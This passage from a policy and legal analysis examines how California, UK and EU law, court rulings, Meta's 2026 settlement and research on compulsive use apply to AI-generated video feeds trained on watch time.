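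None of these experiments tested an entertainment feed trained on watch time. A click on an ad is a single decision, and a love reaction may show only that somebody enjoyed a reply. The results show that companies can use engagement data to change what a model makes and that users respond, but not how far the method could lengthen a video session or whether it would lead to compulsive use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control.

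### Showing intent and foreseeability

Legislators dropped from AB 1709 a test based on whether a feature was psychologically exploitative, whether a company intended it to maximize engagement, and whether it would foreseeably lead to compulsive use. The Attorney General could restore the test by regulation.

Intent to maximize engagement would often be easy to prove. A company that trains a generator has to write down what the training rewards, and it usually keeps records of the tests it used to decide which version to release. Nie and colleagues state that their models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics", which is very clear evidence of intent. In challenging SB 976 in court, Meta, TikTok and Google argued that their employees chose engagement as an objective, which would also help a regulator prove intent.

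A more careful company would say that it aimed for satisfaction, as YouTube's vice president of engineering told the court in that case. Nie and colleagues treat a user's decision to continue a conversation as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content", so the same measurement can be described as either engagement or satisfaction. A court would probably need other evidence to tell the two goals apart. For example, a company that cared about satisfaction might survey users the next day and reject a version that lengthened sessions but left people regretting the time.

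The company could also argue that nobody intended any particular cliffhanger, since the model learned it during training. This would be a weak defence if the law applies to the feature and the feature is the trained generator. It would be stronger under a law that applies to each clip, because it is possible that no employee knew the clip existed.

Foreseeability is a harder question. Engineers who reward watch time can expect a model to make clips that are hard to stop watching, even if they can't say which techniques it will use. But long use isn't necessarily compulsive, and the company could reply that it expected only better videos. The chatbot that ended conversations for no good reason partly supports the company, since its developers presumably did not want that result. It also shows that developers can detect unexpected behavior by testing. Once a company's own tests show that a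 new model increases use at 3 a.m. among 14-year-olds, the company can no longer call the effect unforeseeable.

A regulator could test a per-viewer feed without watching every clip by requiring the company to run the versions of its generator from before and after engagement training on the same prompts and sample profiles. If 10 percent of clips ended unresolved before training and 60 percent afterwards, that would be evidence that the training had caused the increase. Reviewers would still have to decide whether an unresolved ending is psychologically exploitative, and reasonable people would disagree.

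### The March 2026 ruling on California's design code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Two of its provisions might have covered item optimization. One prohibited businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The other prohibited dark patterns, interfaces that undermine a person's ability to choose freely. The trade association NetChoice sued before the Act took effect.

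Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the entire Act in 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept the block on the risk-assessment duty and the provisions tied to it, and told her to reconsider the rest. Freeman then blocked the whole Act again. *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a unanimous Ninth Circuit decision issued on March 12, reversed most of that second order but left the limits on data use and dark patterns blocked.

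The panel first considered the definition of who must comply. The Act lists six indicators that children are likely to use a service, such as an audience with a significant number of children, or games and cartoons that appeal to them. Freeman had held that applying the definition always requires judging a service's content. The panel disagreed because any one indicator is enough, and a business can apply some of them by looking only at who its users are. California had pointed out that children might use ride-sharing and ticketing services, which publish little or nothing.

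NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its uses. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that such a challenger must establish the full range of a law's applications and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the rest. NetChoice argued mainly about companies that publish content, so it did not meet this burden. The panel suggested that NetChoice could have brought an as-applied challenge on behalf of particular members instead. In a footnote, the panel noted that NetChoice never explained whether it was concerned with users' content, content that businesses publish themselves, or businesses' editorial choices. The panel therefore did not consider whether the definition might work differently for each. A company that generates its own feed could still raise that question in its own case.

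The panel also lifted the block on the duty to estimate users' ages and sent that provision back for further fact-finding. The Act lets a business avoid estimating ages if it gives every user the protections that children get, and California had offered evidence of estimation methods that require no extra data.

The limits on data use failed because they did not give fair notice of what they prohibited. California argued that "materially detrimental" had a plain meaning, and offered examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The panel considered those extreme cases and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The Act gives no guidance on these. The provision also referred to harm to "a child", so one child's reaction among millions could make a business liable.

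Three related provisions limited profiling, collecting unnecessary data and reusing data for new purposes. Each had an exception that depended on the "best interests of children". California wanted courts to interpret the phrase as they do in custody cases. But a family court decides what is best for one child after hearing the facts, while a business would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service.

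California also argued that a business breaks the rule only if it knows, or has reason to know, of the harm. A knowledge requirement can save a vague law when the prohibited result is clear and the only doubt is what the defendant knew. Here, a business could know everything about how it used the data and still be unable to tell whether the result counted as material detriment.

The panel applied the same reasoning to dark patterns. The Act defined the term, but the prohibition also covered leading a child to take any materially detrimental action, and the definition did not clarify what that meant. The panel also held that the judge had been too quick to strike down the rest of the Act along with its blocked 90-day period for correcting violations. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a law firm's summary, notes that after the ruling California could also enforce the Act's rules on privacy notices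 that children can understand and on tools for reporting concerns.

For generated feeds, the loss of the rule on detrimental data use matters more than the loss of the dark-patterns rule. A dark pattern is defined as "a user interface", so the dark-patterns rule probably would not have covered a clip with an unresolved ending. The data-use rule would have covered a company that fed a child's history into a generator to keep the child watching. That rule's vagueness would have been a bigger problem for generated feeds than for recommender feeds, because every child would see different clips and the company could not test each one for harm in advance.

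A legislature could avoid this problem by prohibiting a particular use of data and leaving harm out of the definition. AB 2246, the Act's replacement, moves partway toward this. Its exception for profiling refers to a child's safety, privacy or education, which are easier to apply than "best interests". A rule aimed at item optimization could bar operators from using minors' watch time or return visits to train a generator, write its prompts or choose among its clips. A business would know whether it was doing that. It could still train on adults' viewing, which would probably produce clips that hold many teenagers' attention too, and it might defend the practice as protected speech.

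### The jury verdicts

Juries in negligence cases also apply an open standard, which is whether a company took reasonable care. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for Instagram and YouTube, and had failed to warn users of the risks, according to Scientific American. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports that Meta's share of the $6 million in damages was $4.2 million and that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, was $1.8 million.

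The same month, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in a case about children's safety. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason (2026), and Meta said it would appeal. A judge was to decide separately whether Meta had created a public nuisance. This case was less about scrolling, and the state's demands included age checks and limits on encrypted messages.

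A plaintiff could use the Los Angeles theory against any generated feed with the same interface. Negligence does not require a user to have uploaded anything, so a claim could also cover how a company trained its generator, which the feed laws mostly do not. But the plaintiff would have to show that the training, and not the scrolling or the plaintiff's circumstances, caused the harm. That would be very difficult if the company had kept no copy of the clips. One jury's verdict does not bind the next, so the Los Angeles case is better evidence of what jurors will accept than of what the law requires.

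### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims that Instagram and Facebook encouraged compulsive use among children and teenagers. The trial had begun on August 18 in federal court in California, and the settlement still needed the court's approval when the California Attorney General announced it. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion under the main agreement and more than $1 billion under a separate settlement with Texas.

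EFF (2026), which opposes the settlement, sets out its terms for users aged 13 to 17:

- **Time:** a limit of two hours a day across both apps, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. except for messaging. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the limit unless somebody has artificially prolonged them.
- **Interruptions:** pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
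- **Notifications:** none from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or during school hours from mid-August to mid-June.
- **Feed and autoplay:** an option to switch to posts from friends and followed accounts in date order, and an option to turn autoplay off.
- **Appearance:** like counts hidden by default, and no filters that mimic cosmetic surgery.

A parent who supervises the account can loosen these settings. The agreement lasts ten years, and EPIC reports that independent auditors will check Meta's compliance for five of those years.

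The settlement differs from AB 1709 on the most important features, although KALW described the two as similar. AB 1709 prohibits autoplay and addictive feeds for under-16s, while the settlement lets teenagers keep both. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, objects that the algorithmic feed is "largely untouched", since Meta need only remind teenagers four times a year that an alternative exists. It also says the same alternative in the EU has produced no measurable improvement in young people's satisfaction or wellbeing.

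The feature terms apply to Instagram and Facebook, so they do not appear to reach the standalone Vibes app, the Meta AI app or Pocket. A 15-year-old who has used up the two hours could open Vibes and keep watching a personalized feed of generated clips. Clips that people cross-post from Vibes to Instagram do come under the limits, because the limits count all the time a teenager spends in the app. If Meta put a per-viewer feed inside Instagram, the limits would cover that too. Meta might try to use the exemption for long videos by generating one continuous 22-minute stream, but the states would have a good argument against this based on the wording about artificial prolongation.

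Only the filter rule restricts what a generative tool may produce. It prohibits effects that reshape or idealize a user's face in ways that would otherwise take cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup, and it exempts fantasy characters, ordinary makeup effects and parody. The states must send Meta examples of what does and does not count. An AI tool on Instagram that animated a teenager's photograph and narrowed the teenager's jaw would arguably count as such a filter. The rule is specific enough to apply to generated images because it describes a visible result, but nobody has written a comparable description of a clip that is too hard to stop watching.

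New Mexico did not join the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the state had won stronger protections in court, including a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. The ban also restricts what a model may generate, but it covers a recognizable kind of content and would not stop a company from optimizing innocuous clips for watch time.

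Settlements can also contain terms that a state might not be able to impose by statute. Lawfare points out that a federal appeals court had already blocked a California provision on like counts similar to the one Meta accepted in its settlement. Any company that has not settled, including one that launches a new generated feed, can still show like counts.

### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

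The European Commission has taken a broader view of design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It treated infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system together as a risk to users' physical and mental wellbeing. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed that risk and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings.

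The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. Adapting the recommender comes closest to item optimization, because it concerns what the software is optimized for as well as how the app presents the result. For a generated feed, the corresponding change would be to stop rewarding the model for watch time.

The EU's approach does not depend on a list of features, so the Commission could examine a generator's training objective as it would a ranking score. It could also consider signs such as night-time use without inspecting individual clips. But this would help only with a generated feed inside a very large platform such as Instagram or TikTok.

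## What is known about compulsive use

The feed laws are based on the assumption that personalization makes social media hard to put down. Trials on TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese counterpart, provide some support for this. People in two trials used the app less after switching personalization off, and people in a third reported less problematic use. But mental health did not measurably improve in the third trial, the largest, and none of the three focused on children, whom the laws protect.

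Direct evidence on generated feeds is much thinner. Researchers have studied whether viewers can recognize AI-generated video and how they look at it, but these studies do not show whether viewers struggle to stop watching. Sora soon lost about half its users, and Vibes had only about 2 million daily users in November 2025, but we can learn little from these totals about the heaviest users.

### Four meanings of addiction

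People use the word "addiction" for at least four things, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

Time spent is the easiest aspect of app use to measure. Researchers can take it from a phone's screen-time record or ask people to estimate it, which is less accurate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1709 cites a survey in which 21 percent of US teenagers said they used TikTok "almost constantly". Heavy use is not necessarily compulsive, since someone can spend hours on an app, enjoy it, and have no trouble stopping.

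A habit exists when using an app today makes a person more likely to use it tomorrow. Researchers can test for a habit by paying people to use the app less for a few weeks and then ending the payments. If use stays low afterwards, some of the earlier use was habit. Many habits are harmless, such as checking the weather every morning.

Self-reported problematic use means a high score on a questionnaire, which might ask whether people lose sleep over an app or use it longer than they intended. The number of people counted as problematic users depends on the questions and the cut-off score researchers choose. Asking people directly whether they are addicted is even less precise. *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate* (Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly 57 percent of Americans said they were addicted to their phones.

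Compulsive use with harm gives lawmakers the best reason to restrict a product, but it is the hardest of the four to establish. The person must have trouble controlling their use and must suffer harm, and the use must be at least part of the cause. Researchers usually measure control and harm separately, with a questionnaire about control and an interview or another scale for harm such as depression.

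Usage records would be a convenient substitute, because companies already hold them. The European Commission treats night-time use and frequent opening of the app as signs of compulsive use. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers surveyed TikTok users and obtained the app data of 107 of them. Those whom the survey classed as highly likely to be addicted watched for longer and kept coming back during the day, which supports the Commission's choice of signs. But software that tried to pick out these users from basic usage data did poorly. It reached an F1 score of at least 0.55, where

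$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of flagged users who are in the likely-addicted group, and $R$ is the share of that group that the software flags. If both are 0.55, the software finds 55 of every 100 likely addicted users and wrongly flags 45 other people. That may be good enough to warn a regulator about an app, but not to identify which people need help.

### Paying people to use social media less

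The best estimate of how much social media use people would rather avoid comes from a 2020 experiment with 1,933 American adults, summarized in the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). The experiment tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three-week periods and tested two changes.

To look for habit, researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Use fell and stayed lower after the payments ended.

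One experiment tested for self-control problems by giving some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which they usually could not override immediately. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, yet 89 percent used it. Their app use fell and stayed lower, and they were willing to pay to keep the tool. These results suggest self-control problems, because people who trusted themselves to stop would have had little reason to want the tool.

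Participants also reported fewer symptoms of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones mindlessly, and their overall well-being improved modestly. Combining these results with an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than an hour for 32 percent.

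The experiment doesn't show which part of the apps was responsible, because participants cut back on friends' posts, messages, notifications and recommended videos all at once. It also didn't include TikTok. Allcott and colleagues say a key challenge is distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones, and they want platforms to give researchers more data.

### Switching personalization off

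Three trials come closer to testing the assumption behind the laws, because participants kept the app and lost only the personalized feed. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) and *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) concern TikTok, and *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) concerns Douyin.

| Trial | Participants | What changed | Result | Isolates personalization? |
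|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | 1,933 US adults | Payment to cut use for three weeks; optional time limits | Both reduced use, and the effect of the payment outlasted it | No |
| *For you vs. for everyone* | 88 TikTok users | A normal week, then a week with a less personalized feed | Shorter and less frequent use, better self-regulation, less enjoyment | Yes |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 people in the EU | Personalization off for two weeks | Less problematic use; no measurable effect on mental health | Yes |
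| *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | Douyin users | Four weeks with personalization off, or without Douyin | The group without personalization used Douyin less afterwards; the group that had quit did not | Yes |

The EU trial is the most useful for judging the laws because it tested the unprofiled feed that the Digital Services Act already requires. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes what appears to be the same trial, with 700 users and a control group that kept using TikTok as normal. Problematic use fell, but two weeks may be too short for mental health to change.

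Masciantonio and Gugushvili also found that people who switched personalization off felt that TikTok adapted to them less. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, people who felt more strongly that TikTok adapted to them reported better moods. Personalization may therefore give people some pleasure while making the app harder to control.

The 88-person study has the same complication, because enjoyment fell along with use. Some participants may have watched less because the videos were worse. Their self-regulation also improved, which suggests that worse videos were not the only cause, but the study had no control group, so exams or better weather in the second week could also explain the changes. Participants in these trials could also tell that their feeds had changed, which may have influenced their answers.

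In the American experiment, people who had cut back kept their use lower, but oddly, Chinese users who gave up Douyin entirely for four weeks went back to using it about as much as before. They also reported worse mental health, which surprised the researchers. Those who kept using Douyin without personalization used it less afterwards, had a lower opinion of it, and reported working or studying more efficiently. Perhaps four weeks of dull videos changed their opinion of the app, while those who stayed away learned nothing new about it.

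A later Douyin trial, with investigators from the University of Warwick and Peking University, could help explain this. The trial, registered as *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, compares people who log out, so that the algorithm stops working, with people who quit. It uses phone screen-time records as well as surveys. Its registry entry gives dates of December 2024 to February 2025 but still lists the trial as ongoing.

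### Following adolescents for years

Trials last weeks, but serious harm may take years to appear. Cohort studies follow people for longer, but they are observational, so it is harder to tell from them what caused what.

The most widely discussed paper is *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), by Yunyu Xiao and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA. They analyzed data on 4,285 US children from a long-running study of brain development. The children were 10 years old on average when the study began, and in its second, third and fourth years they answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games. The researchers then used a statistical model to group children whose scores followed similar paths.

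Nearly a third of the children in the study had addictive use of social media or phones that rose from about age 11. Children whose addictive use of social media rose had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behavior of those whose use stayed low, and children with high and peaking scores had 2.39 times the risk. Total screen time at the start of the study made no detectable difference, so many commentators concluded that compulsive use matters more than time spent.

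That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Weill Cornell Medicine, where Xiao works, said the study does not prove that addictive use causes mental health problems. The researchers measured addictive use over the same years in which they looked for harm, so some children may have turned to their phones for comfort because they were already unhappy. The comparison with screen time is also uneven, because the researchers used screen hours from age 10 but addictive-use questionnaires from later years.

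*Associations of screen time and physical activity with suicidality in adolescents*, a Danish study of 28,613 people, did find a link between self-reported hours of screen time at age 11 and suicidal thoughts and attempts at 18. Girls who had six hours or more a day were 2.04 times as likely to attempt suicide as girls who had less than two hours, and boys were 3.61 times as likely. The range of plausible values for boys is wide, from 1.89 to 6.89. Only 6.9 percent of girls and 12.6 percent of boys were in the highest group. A child who spends six hours a day on a screen at 11 may well be using it compulsively, so the findings of both studies could partly reflect the same kind of children.

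Neither study isolates personalization. The JAMA results suggest that personalization cannot be the only cause, because children with high addictive use of video games had the largest difference in anxiety, depression and similar symptoms, and many video games have no recommender feed and keep children playing by other means. The difference was small on average, about 2 points on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. Xiao told the hospital NewYork-Presbyterian that the next step was to understand what shapes addictive screen use.

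### Heavy use of chatbots

Chatbots are the most common products that make new material for one person at a time, so they are the closest available comparison for a per-viewer feed. In a four-week study that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to report problematic use, and they socialized less.

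These differences do not show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how much time to spend, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. In OpenAI's companion analysis of real ChatGPT conversations, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

Individual cases show how strong the attachment can be. Lawrence and colleagues describe users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, who pleaded to have their "loved ones" back after the company withdrew an early model. They also cite a lawsuit alleging that a 14-year-old's compulsive use of the service contributed to his suicide. These cases don't show how common such attachment is.

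People can become dependent on generated material without likes, followers or other users, as some have with chatbots. But chatbots answer users and remember earlier conversations, unlike a silent video clip. The comparison fits best for feeds with recurring characters who talk to the viewer.

### How people watch AI-generated video

Studies of generated video have mostly examined whether people recognize, trust or understand it. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), researchers tracked people's eye movements as they watched 80 clips, half of them real and half generated. Each participant saw only the real or the generated version of a scene, and was asked first to understand the clips and then to judge which were generated. Because the researchers chose the clips and the session lasted about half an hour, the study can't show when viewers would have stopped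 on their own.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) examines overconfidence in telling generated videos from human-made ones and how it relates to plans to share them. Researchers made clips with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney and found human-made footage of the same scenes. They tested 58 clips on 100 people, then kept 21 matched pairs on health, the environment and entertainment. These pairs would be useful in an experiment on watch time, because a viewer's preference for one clip in a pair would be less likely to reflect its subject.

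In *PaperTok* (2026), viewers compared short videos about research papers from three AI tools and rated one tool's videos significantly higher on engagement and entertainment. So the way a system generates a video affects how much people like it, although the comparison included no human-made videos. When viewers learned that AI had made the videos, 55 percent said it did not affect their opinion and 36 percent said it lowered their trust. That reaction might be different for entertainment, where accuracy matters less.

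*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes Sora viewers commenting on whether objects moved realistically and working out together what made a clip convincing. Some were startled by the clips. Spotting mistakes can be absorbing, but the appeal may fade as models make fewer of them. A study that counted only viewing would miss these discussions, as well as the Sora fans described by Stratechery who were mainly interested in making clips.

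### How many people used Sora and Vibes

Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios, but its monthly downloads then fell. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites figures from the analytics company Appfigures of 3.2 million downloads in November 2025, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. IBTimes UK reported about 1.1 million for February, about two-thirds below the peak.

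Downloads don't show how many people keep using an app. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora grew to about a million users and then dropped to around 500,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Sensor Tower of 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. If the Journal counted daily users, the two figures are compatible, and about one in nine monthly users opened Sora on a given day.

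Kling, a video generator from Kuaishou, had 7.8 million users that month. Demand may therefore have been stronger for making clips than for a feed of them, though Kling and Sora differ in other ways.

Business Insider's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed* put Vibes at about 2 million daily users on November 9, 2025. Sora averaged about 673,000 that month, by an outside estimate. Rani Molla of Sherwood News considered 2 million low for a product tied to Facebook and Instagram, since Meta's Threads had 150 million daily users. One summary of the Business Insider report gives an increase in Vibes users of about 1 percent a week, but Social Media Today describes a slight decline. Social Media Today also reports that Vibes had 702,000 daily users in India, about a third of the total, and that daily users fell 9 percent in the Philippines and 7 percent in Thailand.

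Curiosity explains part of the Meta AI app's early growth. After Meta added Vibes, the app's daily users rose from 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks to October 17, 2025 (Tubefilter, 2025). Social Media Today put its monthly users at about 30 million in October and argued that most people who tried it were not coming back often. In May 2026, MarketBeat's *OpenAI Shutters Sora* (2026) speculated that Meta might wind Vibes down, but Meta was still updating the standalone app in July.

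### Why weak demand does not show low risk

Weak demand suggests that the first generated feeds did not hold the attention of the typical person who tried them, and it limits how many people they could have harmed. But total use depends mostly on how many people keep an app, so it is weak evidence about whether the heaviest users use it compulsively.

Suppose an app starts with a million daily users, of whom 950,000 watch for 10 minutes a day and 50,000 watch for three hours and can't easily stop. Half of all users then leave, all of them from the 10-minute group.

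| | At the peak | After half leave |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 950,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy users | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total minutes watched a day | 18.5 million | 13.5 million |
| Heavy users' share of minutes | 49% | 67% |

If only casual users left Sora, the press would report a collapse, although as many people as before would use it compulsively. Some heavy users must have lost interest too, but the download figures do not rule out that most of those who left were casual users. Allcott and colleagues also found that self-control problems vary a great deal from person to person, even on popular apps.

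The change in the last row also matters if a company trains its generator on watch time. Two-thirds of the training minutes would now come from people who struggle to stop, so the model would increasingly suit them. The company might not notice, because it would only see watch time per user going up.

Early demand also poorly predicts demand for later products. Sora and Vibes were shared generated feeds, so their figures are of little use in estimating demand for a feed generated for each viewer. OpenAI closed Sora partly to free computing power for other work, not simply because viewers lost interest.

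### From recommender feeds to generated feeds

The case for treating generated feeds like TikTok relies on four claims: recommender feeds lead some people into compulsive use, personalization is a large part of the reason, generated feeds can personalize at least as well, and people respond to generated clips much as they do to filmed ones.

Good evidence shows that some people lose control over their social media use, at least among American adults. The evidence that this loss of control causes serious harm is weaker, because it comes mainly from cohort studies in which the distress might have come first. Feeds are also only one part of the apps these studies cover.

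Personalization seems to matter, because the three trials point in the same direction. The Senate committee's analysis adopted the view that personalized feeds are the "biggest and most central" of the problematic features, but no trial has compared personalization with features such as notifications or likes in a way that would justify that ranking. Children also develop problems with video games, and adults with chatbots, so a generated feed could cause compulsive use even if it ignored the viewer's history. A law that restricts only personalization would not address that risk.

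Whether generated feeds can personalize as well as existing feeds depends on the product. A feed that draws on a shared pool of generated clips ranks them with the same kind of software as TikTok, but has fewer to choose from. A feed that generates clips for each viewer has to make something better than the best of millions of existing posts. The closest commercial test, Kuaishou's, produced a small gain in ad revenue, which is not evidence that generated entertainment is much harder to put down.

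The last claim has the least support. Lawrence and colleagues note that former technology executives have compared platforms to slot machines, which keep people playing by paying out unpredictably. A recommender feed is similarly unpredictable when a wonderful video follows several poor ones. Generated clips could plausibly be so uniformly pleasant that viewers lose interest, or a company could train its model to vary their quality.

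Likes and friends' reactions may also contribute to compulsive use. Vibes has them, but a feed that nobody else can see does not, which could make a private feed easier to leave. Fewer people would notice, though, if someone watched it late into the night.

The inference is therefore fairly strong for shared generated feeds, which keep the same ranking, autoplay and social features and change only the clips. It is closer to a guess for per-viewer feeds, where the personalization method and the clips are both new and there are no social features.

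### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the uncertain claims with their own short-video app, which would let them control every clip. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a suitable platform. In a trial run with 1,000 popular short videos, its developers compared choosing the next video by similarity with choosing it by diversity. The software records whether a viewer continues to another video, returns to the feed or leaves, so researchers can directly measure the probability of continuing, which determines how long a session lasts.

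Participants would be randomly assigned to one of five groups. Two groups would see filmed clips, one in random order and one personalized. Two more would see generated clips of the same scenes, split the same way. The last group would see clips made for each viewer by a model trained on watch time.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Filmed clips: personalized against random order | Whether personalization makes filmed clips harder to stop watching |
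| Generated clips: personalized against random order | Whether personalization has the same effect on generated clips |
| Personalized feeds: generated against filmed clips | Whether generated clips hold people more or less than filmed ones |
| Clips made for each viewer against a personalized choice from a generated pool | Whether making clips for one person adds to the effect |

Watch time alone would not show compulsive use, because people also watch more of what they enjoy. Each week, participants would record how long they meant to watch, and the researchers would compare this with their actual watch time. They would also offer optional time limits, as Allcott and colleagues did, and ask about sleep, enjoyment and loss of control. After eight weeks they would pay everybody to stay off the feed for three weeks, then stop paying and see who came back. More watching would mean a better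 product if a group met its own plans and rarely wanted limits, but a problem if it overshot its plans and asked for limits.

The trial would need many more people than earlier ones, because the important result is the share of people who develop a problem, not the average. For a standard test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

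people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares with problematic use in the two groups. To tell 8 percent from 12 percent takes about 880 people in each group, or 4,400 in all. To tell 8 percent from 10 percent takes about 3,200 in each. The largest of the three personalization trials had 612 participants altogether.

Getting enough clips would be harder than recruiting enough participants. A participant who watched 15-second clips for half an hour a day would see 6,720 in eight weeks, and a personalized feed would need a pool several times larger to choose from. The 21 matched pairs in *Sure Enough to Share?* would last a few minutes. Researchers would have to generate counterparts for tens of thousands of filmed clips, which is expensive but gets cheaper as models improve.

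An eight-week trial would have to start with adults and set a rule for stopping early, since one group's feed would be designed to be hard to leave. It could reveal a loss of control but not an effect on depression or suicide years later. Meta could run a cheaper version now by switching off personalization for a random group of adult Vibes users, as the EU trial did with TikTok, and letting outside researchers survey both groups.

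## Risk assessments for content that does not exist in advance

The Children's Code, the Online Safety Act and California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act all include a duty to assess risks. Lawmakers wrote these duties for services whose posts, features and complaints a company can examine. The operator of a feed generated for each viewer has no posts to examine before launch, so it would have to test the model by generating a large sample of clips and counting the harmful ones.

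None of the three duties explicitly requires that kind of test. California's duty is also not in effect, because a federal appeals court held in 2024 that it forced companies to express opinions about speech. A newer California law on chatbots comes closer to requiring one, but it probably covers only feeds that can talk with their viewers.

### What each assessment covers

Under the Children's Code, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a structured review of the risks its use of personal data creates. According to the ICO's *Data protection impact assessments*, the company should begin early in the service's design, before it processes any data, and take account of children's different ages and needs. The Code's list of possible harms includes compulsive use, excessive screen time and poor sleep as well as harmful content, so the assessment covers the main concerns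 behind the feed laws.

The ICO's *DPIA template* has separate columns for the likelihood and severity of each harm, and companies may need to rate different age groups separately. According to the ICO's *Supporting children's best interests*, a company must consult the ICO before processing children's data if a risk stays high despite its precautions. The ICO has enforced the basic duty to carry out an assessment, for example by fining Imgur's owner for not having one.

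The children's risk assessment under the Online Safety Act starts from kinds of harmful content, such as posts that encourage self-harm or eating disorders. A company must assess how likely children are to encounter each kind on its service and how badly it could affect them. It must also consider its algorithms and any features, such as autoplay, that affect how much children use the service. Ofcom expects companies to draw on users' complaints and reports and on past incidents. A company must make a further assessment before significantly changing the service's design or operation. Because the Act mainly governs content that users share, it would not require these assessments for most feeds generated separately for each viewer.

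California's version had eight questions. Several were about whether a service's design could expose children to harmful content, contacts or conduct. Others were about whether its algorithms or targeted advertising could harm children, whether it used design features to "increase, sustain, or extend use", and how it handled children's sensitive data. A business had to answer them for every product or feature that children were likely to use. It then had to write a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks before any child gained access, and give its reports to the Attorney General on request.

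### Why the Ninth Circuit kept California's assessment blocked

In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit panel found that it could judge the assessment duty in NetChoice's facial challenge, because the duty raised the same issue for every business. Even a company that concluded its new service posed no risk first had to ask whether children might see something harmful there.

The panel found that the duty compelled speech, because companies had to tell the state what they thought could harm children. It also found that requiring companies to reduce the risks they identified made them act as censors. California replied that the reports were confidential, but the panel noted that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government sees a statement.

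California also argued that the duty concerned data practices, not content. The panel showed the difficulty with the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the service, based on its profiling, then shows the student more material on the subject. The company can't decide whether this is a risk without deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful.

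The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling goal. It suggested that California could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, taught families to use them, and relied on existing criminal law. It also quoted a brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the duty would affect mental health resources, reporting on school shootings and teenagers' own posts about a breakup. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* (2026) lists the assessment duty among the provisions still not in effect after the March 2026 ruling.

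The panel's alternatives would work less well on a feed generated for each viewer. A filter that uses a list of known videos or accounts would not recognize a clip the model had just made, so it would have to classify each clip as it arrived. Parents could still block the whole app.

### An assessment that might survive

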